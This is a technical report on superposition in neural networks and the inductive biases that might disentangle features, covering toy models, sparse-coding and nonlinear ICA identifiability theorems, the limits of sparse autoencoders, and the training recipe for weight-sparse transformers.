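# Inductive Biases for Disentangling Superposition in Neural Networks

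## Superposition, polysemantic neurons and why a bias is needed

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers stand for. This is hard because each number usually doesn't stand for just one thing. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the properties have to share dimensions. Researchers have therefore looked for constraints, on the network or on the tool used to interpret it, that would separate the properties. Such a constraint is an inductive bias, which is anything in the architecture, the objective or the training procedure that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

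### Features, neurons and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "inside a quoted string" for a model that reads computer code. This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three versions and tentatively settles on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer's output after the activation function, a nonlinear step. The simplest activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer reads from and writes to a running vector called the residual stream, whose coordinates are called residual channels.

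A neuron or channel is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* uses this example, which goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), an early study of image models. Such neurons are common. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2020 in which the neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. It also describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons (under 2%).

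To see how features could share neurons, suppose that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and strength xᵢ, the layer holds the sum of all the xᵢWᵢ. The simplest way to estimate xᵢ is to take the inner product of that sum with Wᵢ. If the directions are at right angles and have length one, the result is exactly xᵢ. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and the result also includes part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with Wᵢ, an error called interference.

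*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with colours. It places red, green and blue in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A dark red (one third of full red, with no green or blue) then lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, with two thirds each of green and blue), so the two can't be distinguished from the point alone. The ambiguity disappears if each colour mixes at most two of the three. Sharing dimensions works because features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

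Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features, each on its own neuron. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions stay at right angles and both features can still be fully recovered. The paper therefore defines superposition without reference to neurons. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to read each feature to a stated accuracy. Usage varies, and *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) calls a model "more monosemantic" when its features overlap less, whether or not they line up with neurons.

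### Two features in one dimension

The idea of superposition is older than the experiments on it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern version to studies of word embeddings and notes its close relation to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. What Elhage and colleagues added was a network small enough to understand completely. It squeezes n features into m dimensions and tries to restore them:

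x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of true feature values, W is a matrix with one column per feature, Wx is the compressed vector, and b is a bias, a constant added to each output. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and is otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues compared three natural settings of W: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions with W = [1, −1]. The figures below were calculated for this report and are not from their paper. Suppose the features are independent and equally important, and each is present with probability p. Each feature has mean p/2 and mean square p/3.

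Suppose the network keeps only the first feature. It reconstructs it perfectly, and its best constant output for the second is that feature's mean. The expected squared error is therefore the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

Now suppose the model stores both features, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. The single hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is absent, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0, and each is off by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. Errors therefore occur only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², and the total squared error is then twice the square of the smaller value. For two numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller averages 1/6, so the expected squared error is p² × 2 × 1/6, or p²/3.

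Of these two solutions, sharing has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, its loss is 0.0033, about a ninth of the other solution's 0.0308. At p = 0.01, its loss is about a hundredth of the other's.

The 4/7 threshold is only a rough guide, since other weights and biases might beat both solutions. Shi and colleagues work through a similar case in which features are either on or off, and find that sharing wins below p = 1/2 when the network guesses zero for the feature it drops. If the network guessed the mean instead, the threshold would be 1/3. In each case, dropping a feature adds a loss roughly proportional to p, while sharing adds a loss proportional to p², so sharing is much better for rare features.

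The ReLU is essential to superposition. In a purely linear network, an active feature always adds a false signal to the outputs for features that overlap with it, and Elhage and colleagues show that such a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU sets the false signal to zero when it is negative, and a small negative bias can make a slightly positive signal negative so that the ReLU removes it too. In Shi and colleagues' on/off example, the best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance however rare the features are, while the share explained by the ReLU decoder approaches 100% as they become rarer.

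Trained networks behave much as the arithmetic suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense features, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

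### The hypothesis of a wider, sparser network

Elhage and colleagues then made a much broader claim, that the networks people use in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In this view, the larger network has one neuron per feature and no interference, and the real network is a compressed copy whose neurons are polysemantic because of the compression. This is geometrically possible because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights set to zero. They start from the same idea, that a dense model approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse one.

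The evidence for the hypothesis in full-sized models is indirect, so it is best treated as a good working assumption. Elhage and colleagues note that real networks, like their toy models, often have clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, where one would expect features to be more specific and hence rarer. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real ones. Shi and colleagues list rival explanations for polysemantic neurons, such as rotation and accidents of training, and report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

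The toy model above only stores features and recovers them, so it can't test whether superposition also works when a layer has to compute new features from old ones, as real layers do. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained another kind of network to output the absolute value of each input feature. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. They gave the network 100 features but only 40 neurons. When features were common, each neuron served one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons served several. When each feature was present only one time in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic, and the network still computed a usable approximation.

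A network needs more width to compute with features than to store them. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on features that are on or off, with only a few on at a time. The width needed to store d such features grows with the logarithm of d. A network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any chosen list of d pairwise ANDs ("both of these are present") needs a width that grows at least as fast as the square root of d log d. This matters for disentangling a network because a list of the features stored in a layer doesn't show how the weights turn them into new ones, and some of the mixing may be in the computation itself.

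### Why fitting the data does not separate features

The training objective does not reward separate features, and in the two-feature case it favors superposition. When the features are rare and only one dimension is available, sharing that dimension gives lower error, so a network that fits the data better has more superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly treats superposition as a consequence of permissive architectures, which let training pack features together.

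More width removes the pressure for features to share dimensions, but it does not select the arrangement that separates them. Suppose two features have two dimensions and each is stored in its own, so that W is the identity matrix and the error is zero. Rotating W by 45 degrees makes each coordinate mix both features. But x̂ depends on W only through WᵀW, which the rotation leaves unchanged, so the two networks give the same output on every input and no amount of data can distinguish them. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can also rotate the residual stream without changing what the model computes, by undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it.

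Neurons have less freedom because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes those coordinates special. Even so, a network wide enough to give every feature its own neuron can still put several features on one. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and co-authors in which random initial weights did this and training left the features there. When the features are unknown, as they are in any real model, accurate reconstruction does not identify their directions without further assumptions.

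Small changes in the training objective can determine whether features share neurons. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over networks with 50 neurons trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The first experiment, in 2025, seemed to show the neurons computing more than 50 functions at once. A follow-up traced the advantage to an unintended linear mixing term in the task, and without that term the advantage vanished. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the clean task with two different losses, keeping the features and the number of neurons the same. With squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more, each feature was spread over 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features.

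A bias towards few nonzero weights would select the separated version in the rotation example without increasing the error, because the identity matrix has two nonzero entries and its rotated version has four. Width still matters. W = [1, −1] also has two nonzero entries, but it uses one dimension and gives a shared code with error p²/3, while the identity matrix uses two dimensions and gives a separated code with no error. Gao and colleagues similarly widen their models while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed. Whether this works as well for computation in a language model is an empirical question.

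### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" can refer to several different constraints. A layer with four inputs and four neurons is enough to show how they differ. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by the weights in its row, adds up the results and applies a ReLU.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
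| Neuron 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are nonzero on any one input. This layer's activations are sparse on some inputs, even though all sixteen of its weights are nonzero. When all four inputs are 1, the sums are 3, −1, −1 and −1, so only neuron 1 is active. When only the fourth input is 1, only neuron 4 is active.

Weight sparsity means that most entries of the matrix are exactly zero, for every input. If we keep the four 2s and set the other twelve weights to zero, each neuron depends on a single input, which makes the connections easy to follow. But when all four inputs are 1, every neuron has the value 2, so the activations are not sparse even though the weights are.

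Expert sparsity restores all sixteen weights and adds a router, a small component that selects which part of the layer to run. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 form one sub-network, or expert, and neurons 3 and 4 form another. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the router picks one expert, so the layer uses only eight of its weights. Gao and colleagues class this design, called mixture-of-experts, as weight-dense because almost none of its weights are zero. Features inside the chosen expert can be as tangled as in any dense layer.

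L0, the number of nonzero entries in a vector or matrix, can measure all of these kinds of sparsity, as long as it is clear which entries are being counted. Real systems also combine the constraints. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and only one activation in four is kept wherever the activation limit applies. We therefore can't credit weight sparsity for any disentangling in those models without checking what the milder limit on activations contributes.

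This raises the questions of how far weight sparsity separates features, both in the neurons and in the computation between them, and what else full separation needs. On the second question, Gao and colleagues write that weight sparsity might not be the only inductive bias required, and name expert sparsity as a candidate.

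## When sparsity makes hidden features recoverable in theory

In statistics, identifiability is the question of whether data determine their hidden causes. Features are identifiable if any two explanations of the same data agree on what the features are, apart from their order and scale, which are arbitrary choices of numbering and units. Without some restriction on the explanations, two of them can fit the data perfectly and disagree about every feature.

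### Independent factors and the rotated Gaussian

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) assume that an unknown function turns several hidden factors into observations, and that the factors are statistically independent and have a probability density. They prove that for any such factors there are infinitely many alternative sets, each with every new factor depending on all of the original ones, that are also independent, have the same distribution and can produce the same observations.

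Two Gaussian factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Both new factors have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₂ and z₁, which is zero. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. If a function g produces the observations from the old factors, we can produce the same observations from the new factors by rotating them back and applying g. We therefore can't tell which pair is the real one by collecting more data. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, has the same weakness. Ridgeway (2016) points out in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* that its solutions are unique only up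 to rotation.

The trick also works for factors that aren't Gaussian. Locatello and colleagues convert each factor to its percentile, convert the percentile to the Gaussian value at that percentile, rotate, and then undo both conversions. Suppose two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, with values 0.84 and 0.50. The matching Gaussian values are about 1 and 0. The rotation turns them into 0.71 and −0.71, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.24. The new factors are again uniform and independent, but a change in either old factor changes both of them.

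Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. Random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They conclude that the learner needs a bias toward certain solutions and that those solutions must be the right ones for the data. A preference for sparse solutions, for example, helps only if the hidden features are in fact sparse.

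Their theorem doesn't rule out every positive result. It allows any function from factors to observations and assumes that the factors have a density, which isn't true of features that are exactly zero most of the time. The theory of sparse coding instead assumes a linear function and features that are mostly zero.

### Sparse codes when the directions are known

Let the dictionary A be a matrix with n rows whose m columns are the feature directions. A list of feature strengths a, called a code, produces the activation vector y = Aa. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. When there are more features than dimensions (m > n), infinitely many codes produce each y, but there may be only one that is k-sparse.

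Different k-sparse codes always give different points y exactly when every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a combination of the others. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves both directions. If two different k-sparse codes give the same y, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and A sends it to zero, so some set of at most 2k columns is dependent. Conversely, if 2k columns are dependent, some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, is zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two k-sparse codes for the same point. The condition is usually written spark(A) > 2k, where the spark of A is the size of its smallest dependent set of columns.

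Consider three unit vectors in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (0, 1), d₂ = (√3/2, −1/2), d₃ = (−√3/2, −1/2)

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses this arrangement to represent rock, paper and scissors. No two of the vectors are parallel, but the three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. For k = 1 the condition is 3 > 2, so any single active feature is recoverable, which is enough for a game in which a player shows one sign at a time. For k = 2 the condition would be 3 > 4, which is false, and recovery can fail. Because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) map to the same point. No other arrangement in the plane would help, since any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. In n dimensions, the condition can hold only if 2k is at most n.

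That counterexample requires a negative strength, but many features can't be negative. When no strength is negative, two active features are recoverable even in this example. The only way to change the code without moving the point is to add the same amount to all three strengths, and adding a positive amount to a non-negative code makes all three features active. This is why the colours in the previous section were distinguishable when each mixed at most two of red, green and blue. The spark condition is therefore stricter than necessary for non-negative codes, although it is exact for codes with arbitrary signs.

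The condition is easier to meet in high dimensions than in the plane. Hillar and Sommer (2011) note in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that random directions satisfy it with very high probability once n is at least a constant times k log(m/k). The number of dimensions, n, has to grow with the number of features active at once, k, but only logarithmically with the total number of features, m. A layer can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, and its activations will still determine which features are active.

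### Sparse codes when the directions are unknown

An interpretability researcher has to infer the dictionary as well as the codes. Hillar and Sommer prove that the same spark condition is sufficient for this harder problem if the data are varied enough. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with k-sparse codes is then the original one up to order and scale.

For k = 1, the proof is short. Suppose m data points each have a different feature switched on. In any alternative dictionary, each point must be a multiple of a single column. No two points can be multiples of the same column, because two of the original directions would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. So the columns of the two dictionaries match one to one. For larger k, Hillar and Sommer's proof requires points from every combination of k features, and they show that k + 1 random points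 per combination suffice with probability one.

The theorem's condition can require a lot of data. With 1,000 features and three active at a time, there are about 166 million combinations, so meeting it takes about 665 million points. With ten active at a time, it takes roughly 3 × 10²⁴. Fewer points may be enough for recovery, but the data must include some variety in how features occur together. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, one direction can represent both, and there is no way to tell from the data that there were two. Features of text are often correlated, so this is a concern for language models.

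Exact reconstruction is the other demanding assumption. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) relaxes it and proves that the codes and dictionary are unique up to an error that depends on the noise. It also gives some guarantees when the rival dictionary has more columns than the true one. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies uniqueness results to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), wide networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions. It reports that if an SAE that keeps only its k largest activations attains exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error, its dictionary satisfies the spark condition and its features are unique up to order and scale. The spark condition holds because such an SAE can decode a k-sparse code and encode the result again without changing it, which would be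 impossible if two k-sparse codes decoded to the same point.

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions merely because they rarely occur together from features that share them because they are related, such as the days of the week. In the second case, the arrangement of the features carries information that even a perfect dictionary would lose, because it lists each direction separately.

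### Sparse connections in nonlinear mixtures

Weight sparsity restricts which variables can influence which others, whereas sparse coding restricts how many features are active. The closest theory to weight sparsity comes from nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which studies how to recover independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture. In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) analyze the Jacobian of the mixing function, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which observed variable i changes with source j. If that entry is zero for every input, source j has no direct influence on variable i.

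Their central condition, structural sparsity, concerns the pattern of nonzero entries. For every source there must be some set of observed variables that have this source, and no other, in common. The following pattern satisfies it:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Variable 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variable 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose three observed variables each mix two of three sources. Variables 1 and 3 share only source 1, variables 1 and 2 share only source 2, and variables 2 and 3 share only source 3. This mixture meets the condition that, for each source, some set of variables has only that source in common. The condition fails if every source affects every variable, or if two sources affect exactly the same variables. When it holds, along with some technical assumptions, a learner that matches the data and uses no more nonzero Jacobian entries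 than the true mixture recovers every source, up to order and a separate invertible transformation of each.

The intuition is that blending the sources usually creates extra connections, so a penalty on connections excludes the blends. "Usually" matters here, and the technical assumptions are not a formality. Read the table as the weights of a linear mixture of independent Gaussian sources with variance 1. Each variable then has variance 2, and each pair has covariance 1. Now replace the weights:

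| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Variable 2 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Variable 3 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.15 |

Up to rounding, this mixture has the same variances and covariances as the original, and hence the same distribution of data. It also has the same number of nonzero weights, six, so counting them can't be used to tell the two apart, even though its sources are blends of the original ones. Zheng and colleagues rule out such ties with an additional assumption, which in the nonlinear case requires, among other things, that the Jacobian vary enough from one input to another. They expect this assumption to hold almost always. Still, the example shows that finding a mixture with the fewest connections doesn't by itself guarantee that the original sources have been recovered.

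Sparsity can also apply to how hidden factors change over time. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, assume that each factor depends on only a few past factors and a few observed actions. Their example is a sequence of images of a tree, a robot and a ball, with a remote control that steers the robot. If a model represents the scene by the sum and the difference of the robot's and the tree's positions, steering the robot changes both numbers, so the model needs two connections from the remote control instead of the one in the true description. When the factors respond strongly enough to the past and to the actions, the data determine them up to a linear transformation. A preference for few connections then removes the remaining mixing, provided that the true graph of connections meets a further criterion. *Nonparametric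 Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) shows that assuming the factors are independent given the past is not enough without this preference, using two models that generate the same observations from different factors and different graphs.

None of these theorems allows more features than dimensions. The main theorem of Zheng and colleagues requires an invertible mixing function and as many observed variables as sources. Their variants allow more observed variables than sources, and so does *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023). Lachapelle and colleagues assume at most as many factors as observed dimensions. In superposition, the features outnumber the dimensions, so the theorems could apply to a network only if it is wide enough to have at least one dimension per feature. This makes them relevant to weight-sparse models, but they don't show how to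 read features out of a narrow dense model.

The experiments give moderate support. In simulations that met the assumptions, Zheng and colleagues' method recovered the sources better than an unrestricted baseline did, and on drawings of triangles it found factors that looked like rotation, width, height and grey level. However, their training penalty was on the sum of absolute values in the Jacobian of the inverse function, which maps observations to sources. The theorem instead counts nonzero entries in the Jacobian of the forward function. These two measures can differ a great deal. For example, the first table above has three zeros, and its inverse has none. Zheng and colleagues also describe cases where the sparsity assumption fails, such as when microphones in a safari park are so close together that each records every animal.

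Another strong assumption is that the sources are statistically independent. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) describes related methods that rely on sparse Jacobians to identify the sources without this assumption or auxiliary variables.

### Where sparse autoencoders lose features

Sparse coding theory guarantees that a unique code exists, but an SAE may not find it, because an SAE computes its code in one step, by multiplying the activations by a matrix and applying an activation function. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether that step recovers the true features. The paper's SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no bias terms. If those weights are the true feature directions W, the SAE turns the true strengths x into ReLU(WᵀWx).

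When three features point 120 degrees apart, each SAE output is the feature's own strength minus half the sum of the other two, or zero if that is negative. In an example from Cui and colleagues, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give outputs of 0.3, 0 and 0, so the strongest feature shrinks and the other two disappear. The outputs are exactly right when only one feature is present. More generally, an SAE with the true directions does not fully recover the features at ordinary levels of sparsity, but Cui and colleagues prove that it does when features become so rare that almost no input contains two.

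Some of the loss in this example is unavoidable. The strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same point, so no method could tell that the third feature was present. But if the true strengths are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the code is unique by the argument above, because only two features are active and none is negative. The SAE still returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Its single encoding step loses one of the features, although the activations contain enough information to recover both. A slower procedure that searched for the sparsest non-negative code would find them. Cui and colleagues conclude that full disentanglement is mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity, which is too broad. Their examples show a limit of this kind of encoder, and other methods can recover some sparse codes that this encoder misses.

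Cui and colleagues' claim that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error is also poorly supported, because the proof relies on a condition for a zero gradient, which a point can satisfy without being a minimum. A simple counterexample is an SAE with four latents (its hidden units) that read right, left, up and down in the plane. Since ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v for any number v, this SAE reconstructs every point perfectly, whereas the SAE with the three true directions makes an error whenever two features are active together. But only the latent that reads up points along a true feature direction, and the other two features have no latent of their own. Cui and colleagues leave out the sparsity penalty that many SAEs have, and the example shows that without such a penalty or a strict limit on active latents, minimising the reconstruction error can fail to recover the true features.

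The result for very rare features covers only mild superposition. It requires all feature directions to be at least 90 degrees apart, and n dimensions have room for at most 2n such directions. This excludes the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy model, which has five features in two dimensions, and Cui and colleagues' own simulation, which has 200 features in 20 dimensions. Cui and colleagues note, however, that other activation functions can tolerate some positive overlap. In their simulation, each SAE latent responded to fewer true features as the features became rarer, so the trend may hold beyond the cases the proof covers.

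As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose reweighting the training loss. An SAE minimises the error in the activations, while a researcher cares about the error in the features, and these errors differ where features overlap. The reweighted loss counts errors more heavily in input dimensions that are closer to monosemantic than in those that many features share. True overlaps are unknown in a real model, so the method uses variance as a proxy. On the small language model Pythia-160M, reweighting added an average of 3.8 percentage points to a score for how well short descriptions predict when a latent activates. This is only indirect evidence of recovery, because a latent that is easy to describe need not match a true feature. The method also assumes that some input dimensions are closer to monosemantic than others, but in the residual stream, a rotation could mix them all without changing the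 model's behaviour.

### What it costs to compute without superposition

So far the features only had to be stored and read. A network that computes new features needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons for m outputs, by Adler and Shavit's lower bound from the previous section. They also prove that it needs at least on the order of m log m parameters.

These expressions come from a counting argument. Suppose a network has m on/off inputs and m outputs, and each output is the AND of some chosen pair of inputs. There are about m²/2 possible pairs for each output, so there are about (m²/2)ᵐ possible lists of pairs. A network that can be set to compute any of these lists needs a different parameter setting for each one, so its parameters must carry about 2m log₂ m bits in total. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as m log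 m. A dense layer with N inputs and N neurons has N² weights, so N must grow at least as fast as √(m log m).

For m = 1 million outputs, ignoring constant factors, m log₂ m is about 20 million and its square root is about 4,500. A network without superposition could give each AND its own neuron, which adds its two inputs, subtracts one and applies a ReLU. That takes a million neurons but only two million nonzero input weights. But describing this sparse network also requires specifying which inputs each neuron reads, at about 20 bits per connection, or 40 million bits in all. The two networks therefore contain roughly the same amount of information. In this example, superposition reduces the number of neurons by a factor of up to about 200 but shortens the description little or not at all.

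Untangling a dense network need not require more nonzero weights, which is encouraging for weight-sparse models, and Gao and colleagues add none when they widen theirs. But the width may have to grow almost as the square of the dense layer's width. By the same rough scaling, a dense layer of 1,000 neurons could compute as many as 63,000 outputs, and a sparse layer with one neuron per output would be 63 times as wide. Nobody has shown that trained networks come close to this bound, so the width needed in practice could be much smaller.

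The bound also concerns networks that must be able to compute any list, and a particular list can need fewer neurons. Cui and colleagues summarise *Mathematical models of computation in superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) as proving that superposition actively helps a network to emulate circuits efficiently. One of the paper's constructions computes the AND of every pair among m sparse features, with a small error, using about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is fewer than the lower bound would suggest for that many outputs, but it doesn't contradict the bound, because "every pair" is a single fixed list and the parameters don't have to record which list was chosen.

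### From codes and data to trained weights

The sparse coding theorems guarantee unique features when few features are active on each input, whatever the weights are. Setting weights to zero doesn't produce that condition, as the four-neuron layer in the previous section illustrated. The theorems therefore support SAEs and limits on activations more directly than they support weight sparsity, and only to the extent that reconstruction is accurate and the data are varied.

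The ICA theorems describe how data are generated. In a single linear layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so a zero weight means that an input has no effect on an output. In a deeper network, the Jacobian may have few zeros even though every weight matrix has many. If each neuron takes input from ten others, for example, a neuron three layers up can depend on as many as 1,000 inputs. The theorem of Zheng and colleagues also assumes a smooth and invertible function, and a ReLU is neither.

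Both groups of theorems describe ideal solutions, which fit the data exactly or have the fewest possible connections, but training adjusts the weights gradually and stops at a solution that is good enough. For a transformer with few nonzero weights, three assumptions remain unproven: that the computations behind language are sparse in the sense the theorems require, that the model is wide enough to keep them separate, and that training finds the separated version even when a tangled one with equally few weights would work as well.

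## How a transformer is trained with few nonzero weights

A network with few nonzero weights can still be tangled, so a lot depends on how training decides which weights stay nonzero. Gao and colleagues train a model from scratch under a limit on nonzero weights, which tightens as training goes on, rather than pruning a finished model. A LessWrong post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reports a replication of the main results, so the method also seems to work outside OpenAI.

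### The model and its data

The architecture is close to GPT-2. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which contains the neurons. Most experiments use eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. The training text is Python code generated by two versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion tokens consist of simple, repetitive idioms, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. Gao and colleagues hoped that easy text would make interesting circuits appear in small models, but they did not test whether it did.

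The limit on nonzero values applies to every weight and bias, including the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens). The total number of nonzero values, L0, can therefore stay fixed even when the whole model gets wider.

Gao and colleagues also replace GPT-2's LayerNorm with RMSNorm to preserve sparsity. LayerNorm subtracts the average of all channels and then rescales. If a residual stream has four channels with the values (3, 0, 0, 1), the average is 1, and subtracting it gives (2, −1, −1, 0), so two channels that were zero become nonzero. RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, which gives about (1.9, 0, 0, 0.6), so zeros stay zero. Subtracting the average is also equivalent to multiplying by a matrix with no zero entries, which would bring back the dense mixing that the limit on nonzero weights is supposed to remove.

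The bigram table is exempt from the limit. It is a dense matrix that adds a score for each possible next token, based only on the latest token. Without it, the sparse weights would have to memorise which tokens commonly follow which. The table lowers the loss and its entries are easy to interpret, so the exemption seems reasonable. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, though, the table has about 4.2 million entries.

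### One training step

Each training step begins in the ordinary way. The model predicts the next token at every position, and backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight, including those that are zero. The optimizer, AdamW, then updates all the weights. It scales each weight's update using running averages of the gradient and its square, called moments, and also shrinks every weight slightly. After the update, the procedure keeps the largest entries of each matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. The fraction of entries kept is the same for every matrix.

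Suppose a matrix has four weights, only two of which may be nonzero, and the current values are 0.50, −0.20, 0 and 0. An update might change them to 0.49, −0.19, 0.02 and −0.01. Training then keeps the two largest in magnitude and resets the others to zero, so the third weight loses the 0.02 it had gained. It can stay nonzero only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest kept weight, which is easier if that weight has shrunk. The gradients and moments stay dense, so the optimizer keeps the gradient history of weights that are reset to zero. Gao and colleagues mention an alternative from 2021 that stores a full set of dense weights, so the third weight would keep its 0.02 and could grow further. They believe that their own method doesn't explore different patterns of zeros as efficiently as it could, and these resets may be one reason.

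As an exception to keeping only the largest entries, the procedure does not zero an entry if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values. This rule is meant to reduce the number of dead neurons, which contribute nothing. In the ablations it made the loss worse and had an unclear effect on interpretability, and Gao and colleagues aren't sure they would use it again. They suspect that it keeps some useless neurons alive, which could make randomly chosen neurons look less monosemantic.

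### Tightening the limit

Training starts with a dense model and lowers L0 linearly to its target over the first half of the run. If the full limit applied from the first step, the random initial values would largely determine which weights survived. Gao and colleagues found that spreading the reduction over 80% of the run worked better for the largest and sparsest models.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, follows the usual short warm-up and long decay, multiplied by 1/√L0. When L0 falls to a thousandth of its starting value, this factor grows about 32-fold. The learning rate therefore rises while L0 is falling and decreases afterwards, a curve that Gao and colleagues call a "sharkfin". They found that sparser models need larger learning rates, and that lowering L0 gradually brought no benefit without the extra factor. One possible explanation is that larger updates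 make zero weights more likely to exceed the nonzero ones in magnitude.

It is less clear how gradual the process needs to be. Because of a bug, the embeddings and biases went from dense to sparse within a few steps in the middle of training. Fixing the bug made the models very slightly worse, so Gao and colleagues left it in. They also tried schedules that lower L0 rapidly in the first few steps and reached a similar final loss. This matters for larger models, where a long dense phase would be expensive.

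The other ablations are mostly practical:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Warm-up over the first 1% of training | Critical for stability at high learning rates; a longer one helps slightly |
| A cap on the size of the gradient | Essential for stability |
| Attention sinks, which let an attention head attend to nothing | Cleaner attention circuits, with little effect on the loss |
| No information about token positions | Roughly neutral for the loss, but earlier models with position channels had sparser activations inside attention heads |
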